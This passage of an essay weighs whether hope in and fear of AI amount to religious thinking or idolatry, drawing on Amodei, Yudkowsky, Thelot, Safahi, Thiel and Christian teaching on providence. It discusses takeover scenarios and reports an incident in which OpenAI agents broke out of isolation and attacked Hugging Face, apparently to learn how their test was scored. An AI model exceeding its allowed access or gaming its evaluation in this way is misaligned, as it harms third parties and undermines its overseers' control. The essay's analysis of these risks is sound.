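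Amodei applies the same standard to fear. In a footnote to his January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, he writes that prophecies of salvation and prophecies of doom are both unhelpful "for basically the same reasons". This is close to a secular version of the symmetry claim, but he draws a different lesson. He objects to careless thinking, so he recommends being concrete and admitting uncertainty.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who is very worried about AI, accuses Amodei of "asymmetric bothsidesism" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks Amodei attacks people who speak too plainly so that Amodei can look like the sensible middle. Mowshowitz has a point about the label "doomerism", which Amodei uses both for the belief that doom is inevitable and for a quasi-religious way of thinking. Someone could reach that belief by ordinary argument. Yudkowsky, for one, says in Horgan's interview *AI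 Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that he is not religious and that humanity should treat religion as a mistake and say "Oops". He could still have religious habits of thought, which people can pick up from their culture without sharing the faith.

### Why harm needs only an advantage

Sailors and hunters drove the great auk, a large flightless seabird, to extinction in the nineteenth century, even though they could get lost, drown or starve. They only had to be better at catching auks than auks were at escaping, and to keep hunting them.

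Yudkowsky makes the same point with ants. In an interview quoted in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he says that people who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap stood are "not trying to kill the ants". The builders have limited budgets and no interest in ants. The ants die because they are in the way and cannot stop the work.

Amodei asks the reader to imagine advising a government when a country of 50 million people appears, all of them more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to think ten times as fast as we do. He believes this country would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Its inhabitants would have no bodies, but they could take over existing robots such as self-driving cars, design better ones, or pay people to do things for them.

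He leaves open whether an AI would choose to. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI systems seek power, because he thinks its supporters have mistaken a vague argument for proof. But he says that AI systems already behave in strange ways that nobody intended, and that a few of these behaviours could be persistent and destructive in a much more capable system. For instance, an AI might take a moral idea to an extreme, or conclude that it is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else.

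The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a small, real example of harm from limited systems. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI says it did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

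Those agents were not all-powerful. They were able to break into another company because they had considerable skill and large numbers, and because the people who ran them did not know for several days what they had done. OpenAI contained them once it knew. The breach is therefore good evidence that AI systems can do serious damage without anything like divine power, but weak evidence that such systems could resist people determined to switch them off.

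According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions unsettled: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one, and whether a much more capable system could hold out against people. David Watts's point that machines need electricity bears on the last question, because it shows that an AI would have a weakness, as the auk hunters did. People would still have to find and use that weakness in time, perhaps while depending on the same power stations.

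Amodei's five limits apply more to what people hope AI will do than to what they fear. To cure a disease, an AI has to wait for cells to grow, recruit patients and satisfy regulators. An AI that did not care about people could ignore the regulators, and wrecking a hospital's computers takes much less time than developing a drug. Killing everyone on earth would be far harder, and the physical limits would matter there too. Even so, someone who expects a catastrophe may credit AI with less power than someone who expects it to end disease within ten years.

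### The argument from resemblance

Another argument for calling the forecasts religious is based on their plot. In his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared popular books on robotics and AI with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers felt alienated from their world and expected God to end it, make a new one and raise the dead in glorious bodies. The AI writers expected people to move their minds into machines and enjoy a virtual paradise. They could not rely on God to bring this about, so they relied on evolution.

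Samuel made a similar case in a 2023 Vox essay, which Mind Matters' *AI as Refashioned Religion* quotes at length. Samuel wrote that technologists offer eternal life in the cloud and imagine an AI that judges with mathematical certainty what is best. They also present human-level AI as a project that "guarantees human salvation if it goes well" and means doom if it does not. Samuel traced some of these ideas to religious sources, including the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that people and machines would merge in an explosion of intelligence and so help bring about the kingdom of God.

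Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, gives the most detailed comparison of AI forecasts with end-of-the-world prophecies. Thelot divides the prophecies into six stages. The world is in a bad state, a prophet gives warning, people suffer, humanity comes close to destruction, a divine or other higher power steps in, and a perfect age begins. In the AI version, human bodies are frail, technologists promise escape from them, people lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, engineers solve the alignment problem in time, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot concludes that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are mainly of interest as a sign of ancient anxieties.

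The match is looser than it looks because Thelot combines the promises of optimists with the warnings of pessimists, and few people believe the whole sequence. Thelot says the cataclysm is necessary for paradise in both stories, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast no paradise follows it. Yudkowsky does have a paradise in mind, and he told Samuel that superintelligence is humanity's only hope of settling other galaxies. But he thinks building it now would destroy that future, so he wants everyone to stop.

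Critics also assign the religious roles differently. Thelot casts the superintelligence as the Antichrist and the engineers as saviours. Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, puts the superintelligence in God's place. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), she told a British debate that the singularity resembles the rapture, except that technology rather than God saves the chosen. If critics can cast the same machine as either God or the Antichrist, they can fit the religious pattern to a great many stories.

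A cardiologist's warning fits the same pattern. The patient is in poor health, the doctor predicts a heart attack, and months of pain follow. The patient nearly dies, a surgeon operates, and the patient goes on to live a healthier life. Nobody would conclude from this resemblance that heart disease is an expression of ancient anxieties.

Even if a forecast about superintelligence perfectly matched a description of a god, that would not show the forecast was false. Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed around 1930 that the universe had expanded from a tiny, dense beginning. Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. The resemblance was real, but only observation could show whether Lemaître was right. Most cosmologists accepted that he was after astronomers in 1965 detected the faint radiation left over from the universe's early, hot state.

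Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford who has worked on AI in the House of Lords, replied to Singler in the debate that people should not dismiss warnings of extinction as modern myths merely because they sound like old prophecies, since AI is already affecting war, health care and education. His examples show that AI is important now, but not that it could kill everyone. Still, he is right that the resemblance alone is not a reason to dismiss the warnings. Singler may not disagree, because she said her concern was how people describe the risks, not whether AI is dangerous. Thelot does dismiss the warnings because of the resemblance, and the essay gives little other reason for doing so.

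Christians have a further reason to be careful with this argument. If a forecast is doubtful because it resembles the Book of Revelation, then Revelation is doubtful too. Most Christian critics would presumably say instead that the AI story is a counterfeit that puts a machine in the place of Christ. That position is consistent, but a counterfeit prophecy can still be right about a danger.

### Failed predictions

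The argument is stronger when it includes forecasters' track records. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. AI researchers have also made promises that failed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's science funders that the field had fallen far short of its early hopes. Japan's Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of intelligent computer closed in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Climate scientists also warn of disaster, but they can point to decades of temperature projections that turned out roughly right. Sceptics conclude that AI forecasters deserve less trust than climate scientists, and perhaps no more than preachers who set dates.

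This objection is serious but needs qualifying. The list of failed doomsdays would look the same even if the next prediction were true, because nobody would survive human extinction to record a success. The list does show that people predict the end far more often than it comes, so a prediction alone is very weak evidence. But the list is less relevant to forecasts made by methods other than reading dates out of scripture.

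More recently, AI forecasters have also erred in the opposite direction, by underestimating how fast AI would improve. Croft said in the same debate that fast progress had surprised the companies themselves, and that they had repeatedly revised their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Amodei writes that in three years AI systems went from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. Such progress makes it more likely that superintelligence is possible, but it does not show that a superintelligence would kill people, and nobody has a track record of predicting whether one would.

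### What resemblance is good for

The resemblance is still a reason to check for bias. If people raised on stories about the last judgement tend to expect one from anything new and powerful, they would expect one from AI whether or not it was dangerous, so their expectation would be little evidence that it is. This wouldn't change how good their arguments are, but it would give readers reason to examine them more carefully.

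Forecasts deserve the most scrutiny where they fit the old story better than the evidence. Singler wonders why people keep describing AI's future as either salvation or annihilation. The evidence does not obviously favour the extremes. AI might kill a million people, make a few companies enormously rich or cure some diseases and not others, and forecasts that leave out such results may owe something to the story. So may the expectation of a single decisive moment, and the belief that it will come within the believer's own lifetime. Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 percent also deserves suspicion, because it leaves almost no room for a favourable answer to any of the questions Lawfare lists, which are still open.

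In a later article, Samuel similarly advises readers to take apart each side's story and test the pieces. Samuel found the case for doom and the case for AI as a normal technology convincing in turn, and concluded that each was a whole worldview with its own assumptions and values. Vague words make the pieces harder to test. Internet of Bugs complains in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* that people in the industry use "AI" for today's language models, for chatbots and for the machines in *The Terminator*. Evidence about a chatbot may tell us little about a superintelligence, so a reader who does not notice the change in meaning may think a claim has more support than it does.

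Financial interests, like religion, can bias a forecast. In Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, Russell Johnson of the University of Chicago Divinity School cites Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, whose book *The AI Con* attacks the industry's hype. They say that extinction scenarios make AI seem "godlike", and that some of the people who warn of them want to attract investment. Johnson adds the example of a Super Bowl commercial that apparently tries to sell Amazon's Alexa+ by showing it kill the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

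This suspicion is reasonable for executives who warn about a product while selling it, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, by bombing data centres if necessary. Johnson also cites the writer Adam Becker, who argues that even people who sincerely predict doom help the industry by making its products seem powerful. Becker may be right about this effect, but it wouldn't make their predictions wrong.

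The bias can also affect the audience. People who dislike religion may reject a warning because it sounds like a sermon, and believers may reject it because it sounds like a rival faith. Amodei blames the quasi-religious voices of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash he considered inevitable. He believes that by 2026 the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, even though the real danger had come considerably closer.

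## The argument that hope and fear both make AI a god

Few writers argue in full that both hope in AI and fear of it are idolatrous. Most argue at length that hope is idolatrous and mention fear in passing, or they attack people who fear AI and assume that hopeful people are wrong too. The arguments about hope and fear need different premises, so one could succeed even if the other fails.

### The argument from hope

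When Moses was slow to come down from Mount Sinai, the Israelites asked his brother Aaron to make them a god who would go before them, and he made a golden calf. A. G. Elrod, who teaches AI ethics at a Dutch university of applied sciences, retells the story in Christianity Today's *The Silicon Calf* (2025). He thinks the Israelites could not bear uncertainty, so they chose a god they could see and control instead of one who had left them waiting. He believes many people now want artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, for the same reason, and he calls AGI "a god with power over uncertainty".

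Ted Peters, an emeritus professor at the Graduate Theological Union in California, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Technological Salvation?* (2025). He borrows Adam Becker's idea of an "ideology of technological salvation", the belief that once engineers have made AI safe, technology will take care of every other threat. Becker objects that global warming, inequality and the danger of nuclear war are political problems, which better technology will not solve. Peters agrees on theological grounds, quoting Langdon Gilkey, who thought the real threat to humanity was its own disordered desire, which technology makes more destructive and cannot cure.

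Put together, the argument from hope runs like this:

1. Some people trust AI to remove death, want and uncertainty.
2. Only God can remove these things.
3. Trusting a created thing for what only God can give is idolatry.
4. So these people make an idol of AI.

Step 3 is close to Luther's definition of a god as whatever a person expects every good thing from. Steps 1 and 2 are more doubtful.

Elrod supports step 1 with quotations. Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of SoftBank, said that artificial superintelligence "will evolve into Super Wisdom" and contribute to the happiness of all humanity. Demis Hassabis predicted that AGI would cure all diseases. President Macron of France compared a plan for building data centres to the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral. These remarks show large expectations, but people can expect a lot from something without putting their trust in it. A scientist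 can predict that a vaccine will wipe out measles without looking to the vaccine for anything else. Macron may have been admiring how the cathedral was rebuilt, rather than treating data centres as sacred. Son and Hassabis also lead companies that stand to gain from such predictions.

People's behaviour is better evidence of trust. Mark Gilmore, a policy adviser at Britain's Evangelical Alliance, describes in *The Idolatry of Artificial Intelligence* how tens of thousands of ChatGPT users complained when an update made their "AI boyfriend/girlfriend" less warm. They had come to depend on a machine for comfort, though not to save them from death.

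Anthony Levandowski, the engineer who founded a church for AI, fits step 1 almost perfectly. He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he announced its return in November 2023 and claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him in a kind of worship of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything".

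Step 2 is true of some things on the list and false of others. Christians believe that only God can raise the dead, but not that only God can feed the hungry or cure the sick. Elrod agrees, because he says he would not refuse a cancer treatment just because AGI had contributed to it. Peters quotes a useful distinction from Nathan Mladin of the British think tank Theos. Mladin writes that transhumanists, who want to use technology to escape the limits of the human body, treat the perfected body as a project to complete, while Christians expect to receive a resurrected body as a gift.

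So step 2 is most plausible where step 1 applies to the fewest people. The argument covers Levandowski's congregation and people who expect AI to end death, but not a doctor who expects it to end malaria.

Peters's version applies more widely because it does not depend on anybody hoping for immortality. A government might let its arms control treaties lapse because it expects a wise AI to make war obsolete. It would then be relying on a machine to do what, on Peters's view, requires people to change, and neglecting a duty as a result. A critic needs to point to conduct of this kind. Peters wants AI's makers to keep it aligned with human values. He does not conclude that AI is harmless or that Christians should leave it alone.

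### Fear of an evil god

A columnist for Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, makes the most direct attempt to turn the argument against fear. In 2026 the atheist Richard Dawkins, author of *The God Delusion*, wrote with delight about his conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which he calls Claudia. The columnist thinks "doomers", people who expect AI to destroy humanity or think the chance unacceptably high, are making the same kind of mistake on a larger scale, and names it "The Evil God Delusion". The reasoning is roughly this:

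1. Doomers believe that people may build a machine with godlike powers, which would kill everyone and which nobody could stop.
2. Such a machine would be an evil god.
3. No evil god exists or can exist, least of all one that people have built.
4. So doomers are deluded, and they treat a machine as the lord of history.

The word "god" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3. Christians deny that any evil being could be almighty, but they have never denied that one could be powerful. The columnist mentions "unclean spirits and demoniac powers" that may badly afflict people. If such demons can exist, step 3 does not rule out a machine that is far stronger than people but far weaker than God.

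The argument also depends on the machine being malevolent. The columnist admits that some doomers expect AI to kill people by accident, because it has no reason to care about them. In response, the columnist cites the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard's observation that people now treat terrible misfortune as if it were evil, and concludes that doomers are really preaching "a theology of divinely malevolent machines". Baudrillard may have been right about modern attitudes, but the deaths in Yudkowsky's ant example don't depend on whether anyone calls them evil.

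The columnist later makes a larger concession, writing that there is "an element of truth in doomerism" because free will allows human beings to destroy themselves. If so, building a machine that kills them would seem to be one way of doing it. A believer might still think that God would step in before it was too late, but the Evil God argument doesn't establish this.

Wells's remark that the end will come only when God determines is a better basis for this version of the charge, since it does not depend on calling the machine a god. The charge would then hold against someone who thought AI could take control of history from God. But most forecasters have no opinion about whether God controls history, and a Christian who fears AI could say that God might permit a catastrophe, as he has permitted plagues and wars.

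### Fear that flatters the builders

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data and AI software company Palantir, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that Silicon Valley's talk of doom is partly a "fund-raising shtick". His example was unemployment, not extinction, according to Gizmodo's *Palantir CTO Thinks AI-Driven Mass Unemployment Is a 'Fundraising Shtick'*. A company that says its product will put millions out of work is also saying that the product is extremely powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport made a secular version of the complaint in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), arguing that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe are misleading.

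To turn this suspicion into a charge of idolatry, a critic would have to argue something like this:

1. AI companies claim that their machines will have godlike power.
2. People who fear the machines believe the claim.
3. So fearful people honour the machines as much as enthusiasts do.

The conclusion does not follow. A shopkeeper who believes a gangster's threat to burn down his shop may give the gangster what he wants, but he does not honour the gangster and may go to the police. The argument does show that people should not take a company's word for what its product can do, whether the company promises a cure or warns of a disaster.

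Sankar says companies spread fear to raise money, but David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, says wealthy donors spread it and that this hurts the companies. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks blames public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He means a network of billionaires attached to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Each man may be right about some people, but neither account can explain all of the fear. Both also have reasons to want the public less afraid, since Palantir sells AI and venture capitalists invest in technology.

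### Fear that fills the place of God

In the same interview, as Gizmodo also reports, Sankar said that secular people in Silicon Valley are using AGI to fill a "God-shaped hole". He was offering an explanation of why people believe in superintelligence:

1. People need something to believe in, and those without a religion will find a substitute.
2. Secular technologists have found theirs in AGI.
3. So they believe in its enormous power because they need to, and not because of the evidence.

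This explains hope better than fear. James Poulos, also writing for Blaze Media, quoted Sankar in September 2026 as saying that for transhumanists AGI "becomes what they wish were true". People who long to live forever might well wish that a machine could make that possible. It is harder to see why anyone would wish for a machine to kill them. Perhaps some people would like to live at the most important moment in history, even if it is the last, but Sankar would need evidence that this motivates people who fear AI.

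He offers one piece of evidence, that "the people who have religion are the most skeptical". *Excerpts on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, reproduces a report from the National Conservatism conference that makes this generalisation look doubtful. By the end of the conference, "no one seemed to agree with Sankar", and the crowd applauded when Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon compared AI to "a bottomless pit".

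Joe Allen, who has a degree in religion and science and used to appear on Bannon's podcast, takes a similar message into churches. In March 2026 he told several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas that a "tech elite" wanted to replace God with the "religion of AI", as Gold (2026) reports in *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*. In September he debated Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist and co-founder of Palantir, and described AI agents as "algorithmic immigrants" that had already "invaded other companies", according to Semafor's *AI loses a Dallas debate*. A conference and a few speeches are weaker evidence than a survey, but they show that many conservative Christians will listen to someone who fears AI and considers it a false god. Allen, like Lonsdale, has an interest in the matter, since he has made a career of warning about technology.

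Avital Balwit, Amodei's chief of staff, doubts that AI researchers are filling a God-shaped hole. In her essay for The Free Press, she writes that they joke at parties about "building God", but nobody she has met means it literally or thinks they are making something divine (Balwit, 2026, *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*). She has heard her colleagues firsthand, although she works for a company that has reason to avoid looking like a cult. Critics can also use her explanation of the joke, which she takes to refer to future systems that might become "functionally omniscient or omnipotent". Anyone who expects such systems expects far more than Amodei's country of geniuses, even if they never think of praying to them.

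Even if Sankar is right about the psychology, he would still have to show that the danger is unreal, since people can believe true things for bad reasons. He raises that question separately in Briefly's *Palantir CTO says AI doomerism is driven by a lack of religion*, which quotes him asking why better models should lead to a cliff "where they somehow turn us into house cats". It is a good question, but it is an engineering question that religious beliefs will do little to answer.

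### Fear that hides the people responsible

In Bel and the Dragon, a story in Catholic versions of the book of Daniel, the king of Babylon believes that the idol Bel is alive because it eats the food people leave for it every night. Daniel scatters ashes on the temple floor, and in the morning the king sees from the footprints that the priests and their families have been coming in through a hidden door and eating the food he thought the statue ate.

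James McGrath, the New Testament scholar who blogs as religionprof, makes a comparable point about AI. He introduced his September post *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026) with the words "This Is Not Skynet" and promised to show readers where the real threat lies, pointing to "the Humans Holding the Keys". This fits with the warning that he gave, as religionprof, a week earlier, against treating the work of human hands as divine. People who revere a machine are unlikely to ask awkward questions about whoever controls it. Extended to fear, the argument has three steps:

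1. People design AI systems, decide what the systems may do, and profit from them.
2. Those who fear AI as a power in its own right lose sight of these people.
3. So fear, like reverence, gives a made thing a responsibility that belongs to its makers.

Other writers have made parts of this argument. Poulos (2026), in *The backlash against AI reveals it's a terrible scapegoat*, complains that AI seems to have dropped from the sky, and that fear could make people forget "how we got here". The journalist Chris Hedges, who is not a political ally of Poulos, also thinks the greatest risk lies with people, specifically "the military-contracting capitalists behind it" (Hedges, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*). Arc Digital's *Fear of Hypothetical AI Scenarios Distract from the Real World Problems* adds that apocalyptic fantasies can be a useful distraction for anyone who opposes proven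 ways of regulating a disruptive technology, but accepts that existential risk deserves some attention.

Step 1 is true, and step 2 is true of some people, but fear often has the reverse effect. Coxon named the companies he was afraid of. Allen's slides in Dallas included a picture of AI executives' faces on the tentacles of the Shoggoth. The Shoggoth is a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that people in the industry use as a symbol for how little they understand their models. The picture made it hard to forget that there were people behind AI.

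AI also differs from Bel because it can act without being told to. The priests had to come in every night because the statue could not eat, but nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The company was responsible for the agents, but they were still dangerous in a way no statue has been. People can fear the agents and still hold the company responsible, just as a neighbour can fear a savage dog and still hold its owner responsible.

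### Safahi's warning to leaders

Alan Safahi builds AI tools for churches. When Coxon resigned, a pastor sent Safahi a news clip and asked him to address it. His response, *Neither Fear Nor Worship* (2026), is the clearest short statement of this argument. Safahi writes that the stories in which AI destroys us or saves us "make the same mistake". He argues that whether people make AI a devil or a god, they stop treating it as something that answers to them.

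Unlike the Blaze columnist, Safahi does not infer that the danger is imaginary. He writes that nobody fully understands these systems, including the people who train them, and that he will not call the risk overblown because neither he nor anyone else knows that it is. He also says that the race between companies is real and that safety suffers in it because it is hard to measure. His objection is to what fear and worship do to people's judgement:

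1. Frightened leaders freeze and leave decisions to whoever is not afraid.
2. Dazzled leaders hand decisions to the machine.
3. In both cases, people give up a judgement that they ought to exercise themselves.

This version is more modest and more useful than the others. A hospital manager who lets a program decide which patients to treat first makes the mistake in step 2, whatever he believes about God. Safahi recommends that a human answer for every decision that affects a person, and that organisations budget for checking what AI produces.

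But step 1 is a generalisation about how frightened people behave, and Safahi's own example counts against it. Coxon was frightened, yet he gave up a job and spoke in public. Safahi even says Coxon "did his part". Fear makes some people freeze and others act, probably depending on whether they can see anything worth doing.

It is also odd that the argument groups the devil with a god. In Christian teaching, the devil is a creature, much stronger than people and much weaker than God, whom believers should resist (James 4:7). Someone who saw AI as a devil would be seriously mistaken about what kind of thing it is, but would have every reason to fight it.

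Safahi has a commercial interest in his conclusion because he sells AI to churches, and a pastor who was too frightened to use AI or expected it to replace her would be unlikely to buy it. His post also mentions two of his books, one of them a novel about a superintelligence that turns on the people it was built to serve. This doesn't make him wrong, and someone who only wanted sales would probably have called the risk overblown.

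People can also reject both stories without a religious argument. According to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), *Wired*'s founding editor Kevin Kelly refuses to believe in either the heaven or the hell that others expect from AI. Evidence that a catastrophe was likely would count against Kelly's view, but it would leave Safahi's advice largely unchanged because that advice is about how people should respond, not what will happen.

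### Thiel and the Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel, another co-founder of Palantir, thinks fear of catastrophe is spiritually dangerous, but his reason has little to do with idolatry. He has lectured about the Antichrist and discussed him in an interview with Douthat. In one common Christian reading of the Bible, the Antichrist is a ruler who will deceive the nations shortly before Christ returns.

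According to Woodhouse, in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Thiel blames technological stagnation on people who have persuaded the world that science is leading it to disaster. He is convinced that these people want an authoritarian world government, secretly or openly, and that this makes them agents of the Antichrist. That is a critic's summary, and Thiel might put it more carefully. Set out in steps, the argument seems to be this:

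1. Predictions of catastrophe make people willing to exchange freedom for safety.
2. Only a world government could control a dangerous technology everywhere.
3. A government with that much power would be a tyranny of the kind the Antichrist will rule.
4. So people who spread the fear are preparing the way for him.

By this argument, people who fear AI could be right about what it can do and still bring about a tyranny by trying to escape the danger. If there is an idol here, it is the government they turn to in fear, much as Luther's contemporaries made vows to saints for protection from plague. Thiel also doesn't think hope in technology is an equal and opposite error, since he complains that there has been too little progress outside AI. Elrod would more likely see him as one of the calf's worshippers. The Gospel Coalition's *Are You Ready for the AI Apocalypse?* opens with the moment in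 the interview when Douthat asked Thiel whether the human race should survive, and Thiel hesitated at length before answering "yes, but".

Step 2 is the weakest. Nearly every country has joined the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors visit nuclear sites around the world without a world government. Enforcing limits on AI might be harder, because people can copy software in seconds and the chips used for AI have many other uses. Thiel therefore has some reason to worry about how intrusive enforcement would become. The Blaze columnist also worries that people who say humanity cannot be trusted with AI expect to be trusted with the power to stop it.

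Other Christians give AI the opposite role. Gilmore cites the mathematician John Lennox, who warns against dogmatism about Revelation in *God, AI and the End of the World* but insists that "complacency is not an option". On Gilmore's account of the book, AI itself could plausibly be how the Antichrist deceives the nations. Gilmore points out that authoritarian states already use much of the machinery for control, such as surveillance and algorithmic scoring. If that is the danger, racing to build more powerful AI could prepare the way for the Antichrist at least as well as a treaty could. He also notes that countless people have predicted who the Antichrist is and all have been wrong so far, which is a good reason not to base a policy on such a prediction.

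Limits on AI would hurt Thiel's investments as well as his hopes of progress. Thiel, Sankar and Lonsdale also all come from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected people would be.

### Reliance and restraint

People who hope that AI will save the world usually want others to rely on it more, while those who fear that it will destroy the world usually want to restrain it. This is a serious difficulty for the claim that hope and fear both make AI a god, since reliance is most of what makes hope idolatrous, and worshippers do not normally try to restrain their god.

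*Trembling before the religion of AI*, published in Pearls and Irritations, argues that people who trust AI and people who tremble before it are both looking for certainty outside themselves. But the fears it cites from opinion polls include losing jobs and "systems moving beyond human oversight", and people who fear losing human oversight plainly want to keep it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would be unstoppable once it existed, but they also think that people can decide not to build it. A being that a treaty could prevent is not much like God, however dangerous it would be once built. Yudkowsky also shares many of the optimists' hopes. Farrell (2026) writes in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* that Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. He differs from the people building AI mainly because he does not trust what they are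 building.

Allen shows that the idolatry charge can be a reason to resist AI. He opposes it because people treat it as a god that knows better than they do what is good and true. The prophets did not think people who tore down altars were making the same mistake as people who sacrificed on them. Allen may be wrong about what the "tech elite" intends, but his position is consistent and incompatible with the symmetry claim.

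The claim is stronger when applied to some of the people who build AI. In Mounk's interview *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Mallaby, a biographer of Hassabis, describes how people founded one company after another to build AI themselves, partly because they feared what others would build. Hassabis and Shane Legg, who started DeepMind, met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman wanted OpenAI to be safer than DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough.

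In his September column, Poulos sums up the doomers' plan as "Let's create an evil god so we can save the world from it". That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to create it, but it roughly describes the AI companies. A company that responds to the danger of AI by trusting its own AI to protect everyone has gone from fearing AI to relying on it. Oddly for an opponent of the doomers, Poulos approves of Vance's advice that anyone building Frankenstein's monster should stop, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares have been advising. He also quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who says that companies can simply hold back unsafe products and that new laws are unnecessary. But Poulos admits that markets do not always punish people who sell bad things, and Nvidia supplies the chips for the AI race.

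Mallaby thinks the builders' behaviour is ordinary. He says people have always been both excited and scared by technology and have gone ahead anyway. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, says competition keeps alarmed people building. Gilmore explains that some people in Silicon Valley call this kind of pressure "Moloch", after the idol to which people in the Old Testament sacrificed their children, because it drives everyone to give up things that nobody wanted to lose. The name is a metaphor, but it may be a better use of the idea of idolatry than most of the others, because people really do make sacrifices to win the race. The idol would then be winning, and AI would only be what the race is about. Even so, a company that races because it cannot trust its rivals may be trapped in the race without worshipping anything.

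Fear can also turn into resignation. A man who stops voting, protesting or planning for his children because he is certain that AI will kill everyone treats the machine as fate. In practice, he does as little to restrain it as an enthusiast does. The complaint that fear makes AI the lord of history has some force here, and Safahi's frozen leader is an example. But people can be resigned to cancer or climate change in the same way without making gods of them, and the man is mistaken about his own power at least as much as about the machine's.

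McGrath's concern about the people who control AI holds up best despite the difference between reliance and restraint, because it applies equally to both hope and fear. Son said that superintelligence will "evolve" into wisdom, as though no company were building it. People who say AI will cure cancer leave out the scientists, the patients in the trials and the taxpayers, while people who say AI will kill us leave out the companies and the governments that let them proceed. Both groups can correct these omissions without anyone becoming less afraid. Jill Lepore, the historian whom Hedges interviewed, worries more about the men behind AI than about the machines, and concludes that technology companies should not be allowed to run this risky technology without public oversight.

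## Whether God would let humanity destroy itself

Some believers think it is a religious error to fear extinction, whether or not anyone treats AI as a god. They believe God has promised to keep humanity alive, so a person who fears that AI will kill everyone is doubting God's word. People who tell others not to fear AI often seem to rely on this belief without stating it. Set out in full, the argument is this:

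1. God has promised that humanity will survive until he ends history himself.
2. Nothing that people make can stop God from keeping a promise.
3. So AI will not wipe out humanity before then.
4. So anyone who fears that it will is denying providence, God's care for and government of the world.

It is tempting to add a fifth step, that believers therefore need not do anything about the danger.

An essayist for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, applied a version of this argument to AI in November 2023. The essayist wrote that people of faith believe a good and all-powerful being created humans for a purpose, and that "it is not possible to develop something with sufficient power to annul that". But the essayist thought people without a traditional faith have good reason to be afraid, and would be naive not to be.

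That essay does not cite a particular promise, but others cite what God says after the Flood. In Genesis 8:21-22, he resolves never again to destroy every living creature as he has done, and says that seedtime and harvest, summer and winter, day and night will not cease while the earth remains. In Genesis 9:11, he promises Noah that no flood will ever again destroy all life. In Desiring God's *Noahic Covenant and Nuclear War*, a letter from the Cold War, the Baptist pastor John Piper admits that God may have been talking only about floods. But Piper thinks the words about the seasons extend to any disaster that would make the earth unlivable, and that they seem "to rule out universal devastation short of Christ's coming".

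In Matthew 16:18, Jesus tells Peter that he will build his church and that the gates of Hades will not prevail against it. In 1 Thessalonians 4:17, Paul writes that when Christ returns, believers who are still alive will rise with those who have died to meet him in the air.

The strongest argument in these texts that God would not let humanity destroy itself comes from an atheist who grew up Catholic. It appears in a comment objecting to *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, a Catholic priest's essay about extinction on the Effective Altruism Forum. Christians profess in their creeds that Christ will come to judge the living and the dead. Some people must therefore be alive when he comes, and the church must still exist, so humanity cannot die out first. The argument applies equally to a flood, a bomb or a machine, and it relies on a doctrine that nearly all churches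 share. The commenter thought that Christians could not take the possibility of extinction seriously and remain Christians, but was not recommending complacency.

### Whether the promises cover self-destruction

In *The Genesis Flood and the Nuclear Holocaust*, an article from the 1980s, the biblical scholar Richard Bauckham argues that God's promise to Noah does not cover nuclear war. The promise addressed early peoples' fear of natural forces they could not control. Nobody in Genesis imagined that people might become able to cause as much destruction as the Flood. God's promise not to destroy the earth therefore does not commit him to stopping people from destroying it. Bauckham adds that God might judge people by leaving them to the consequences of their actions.

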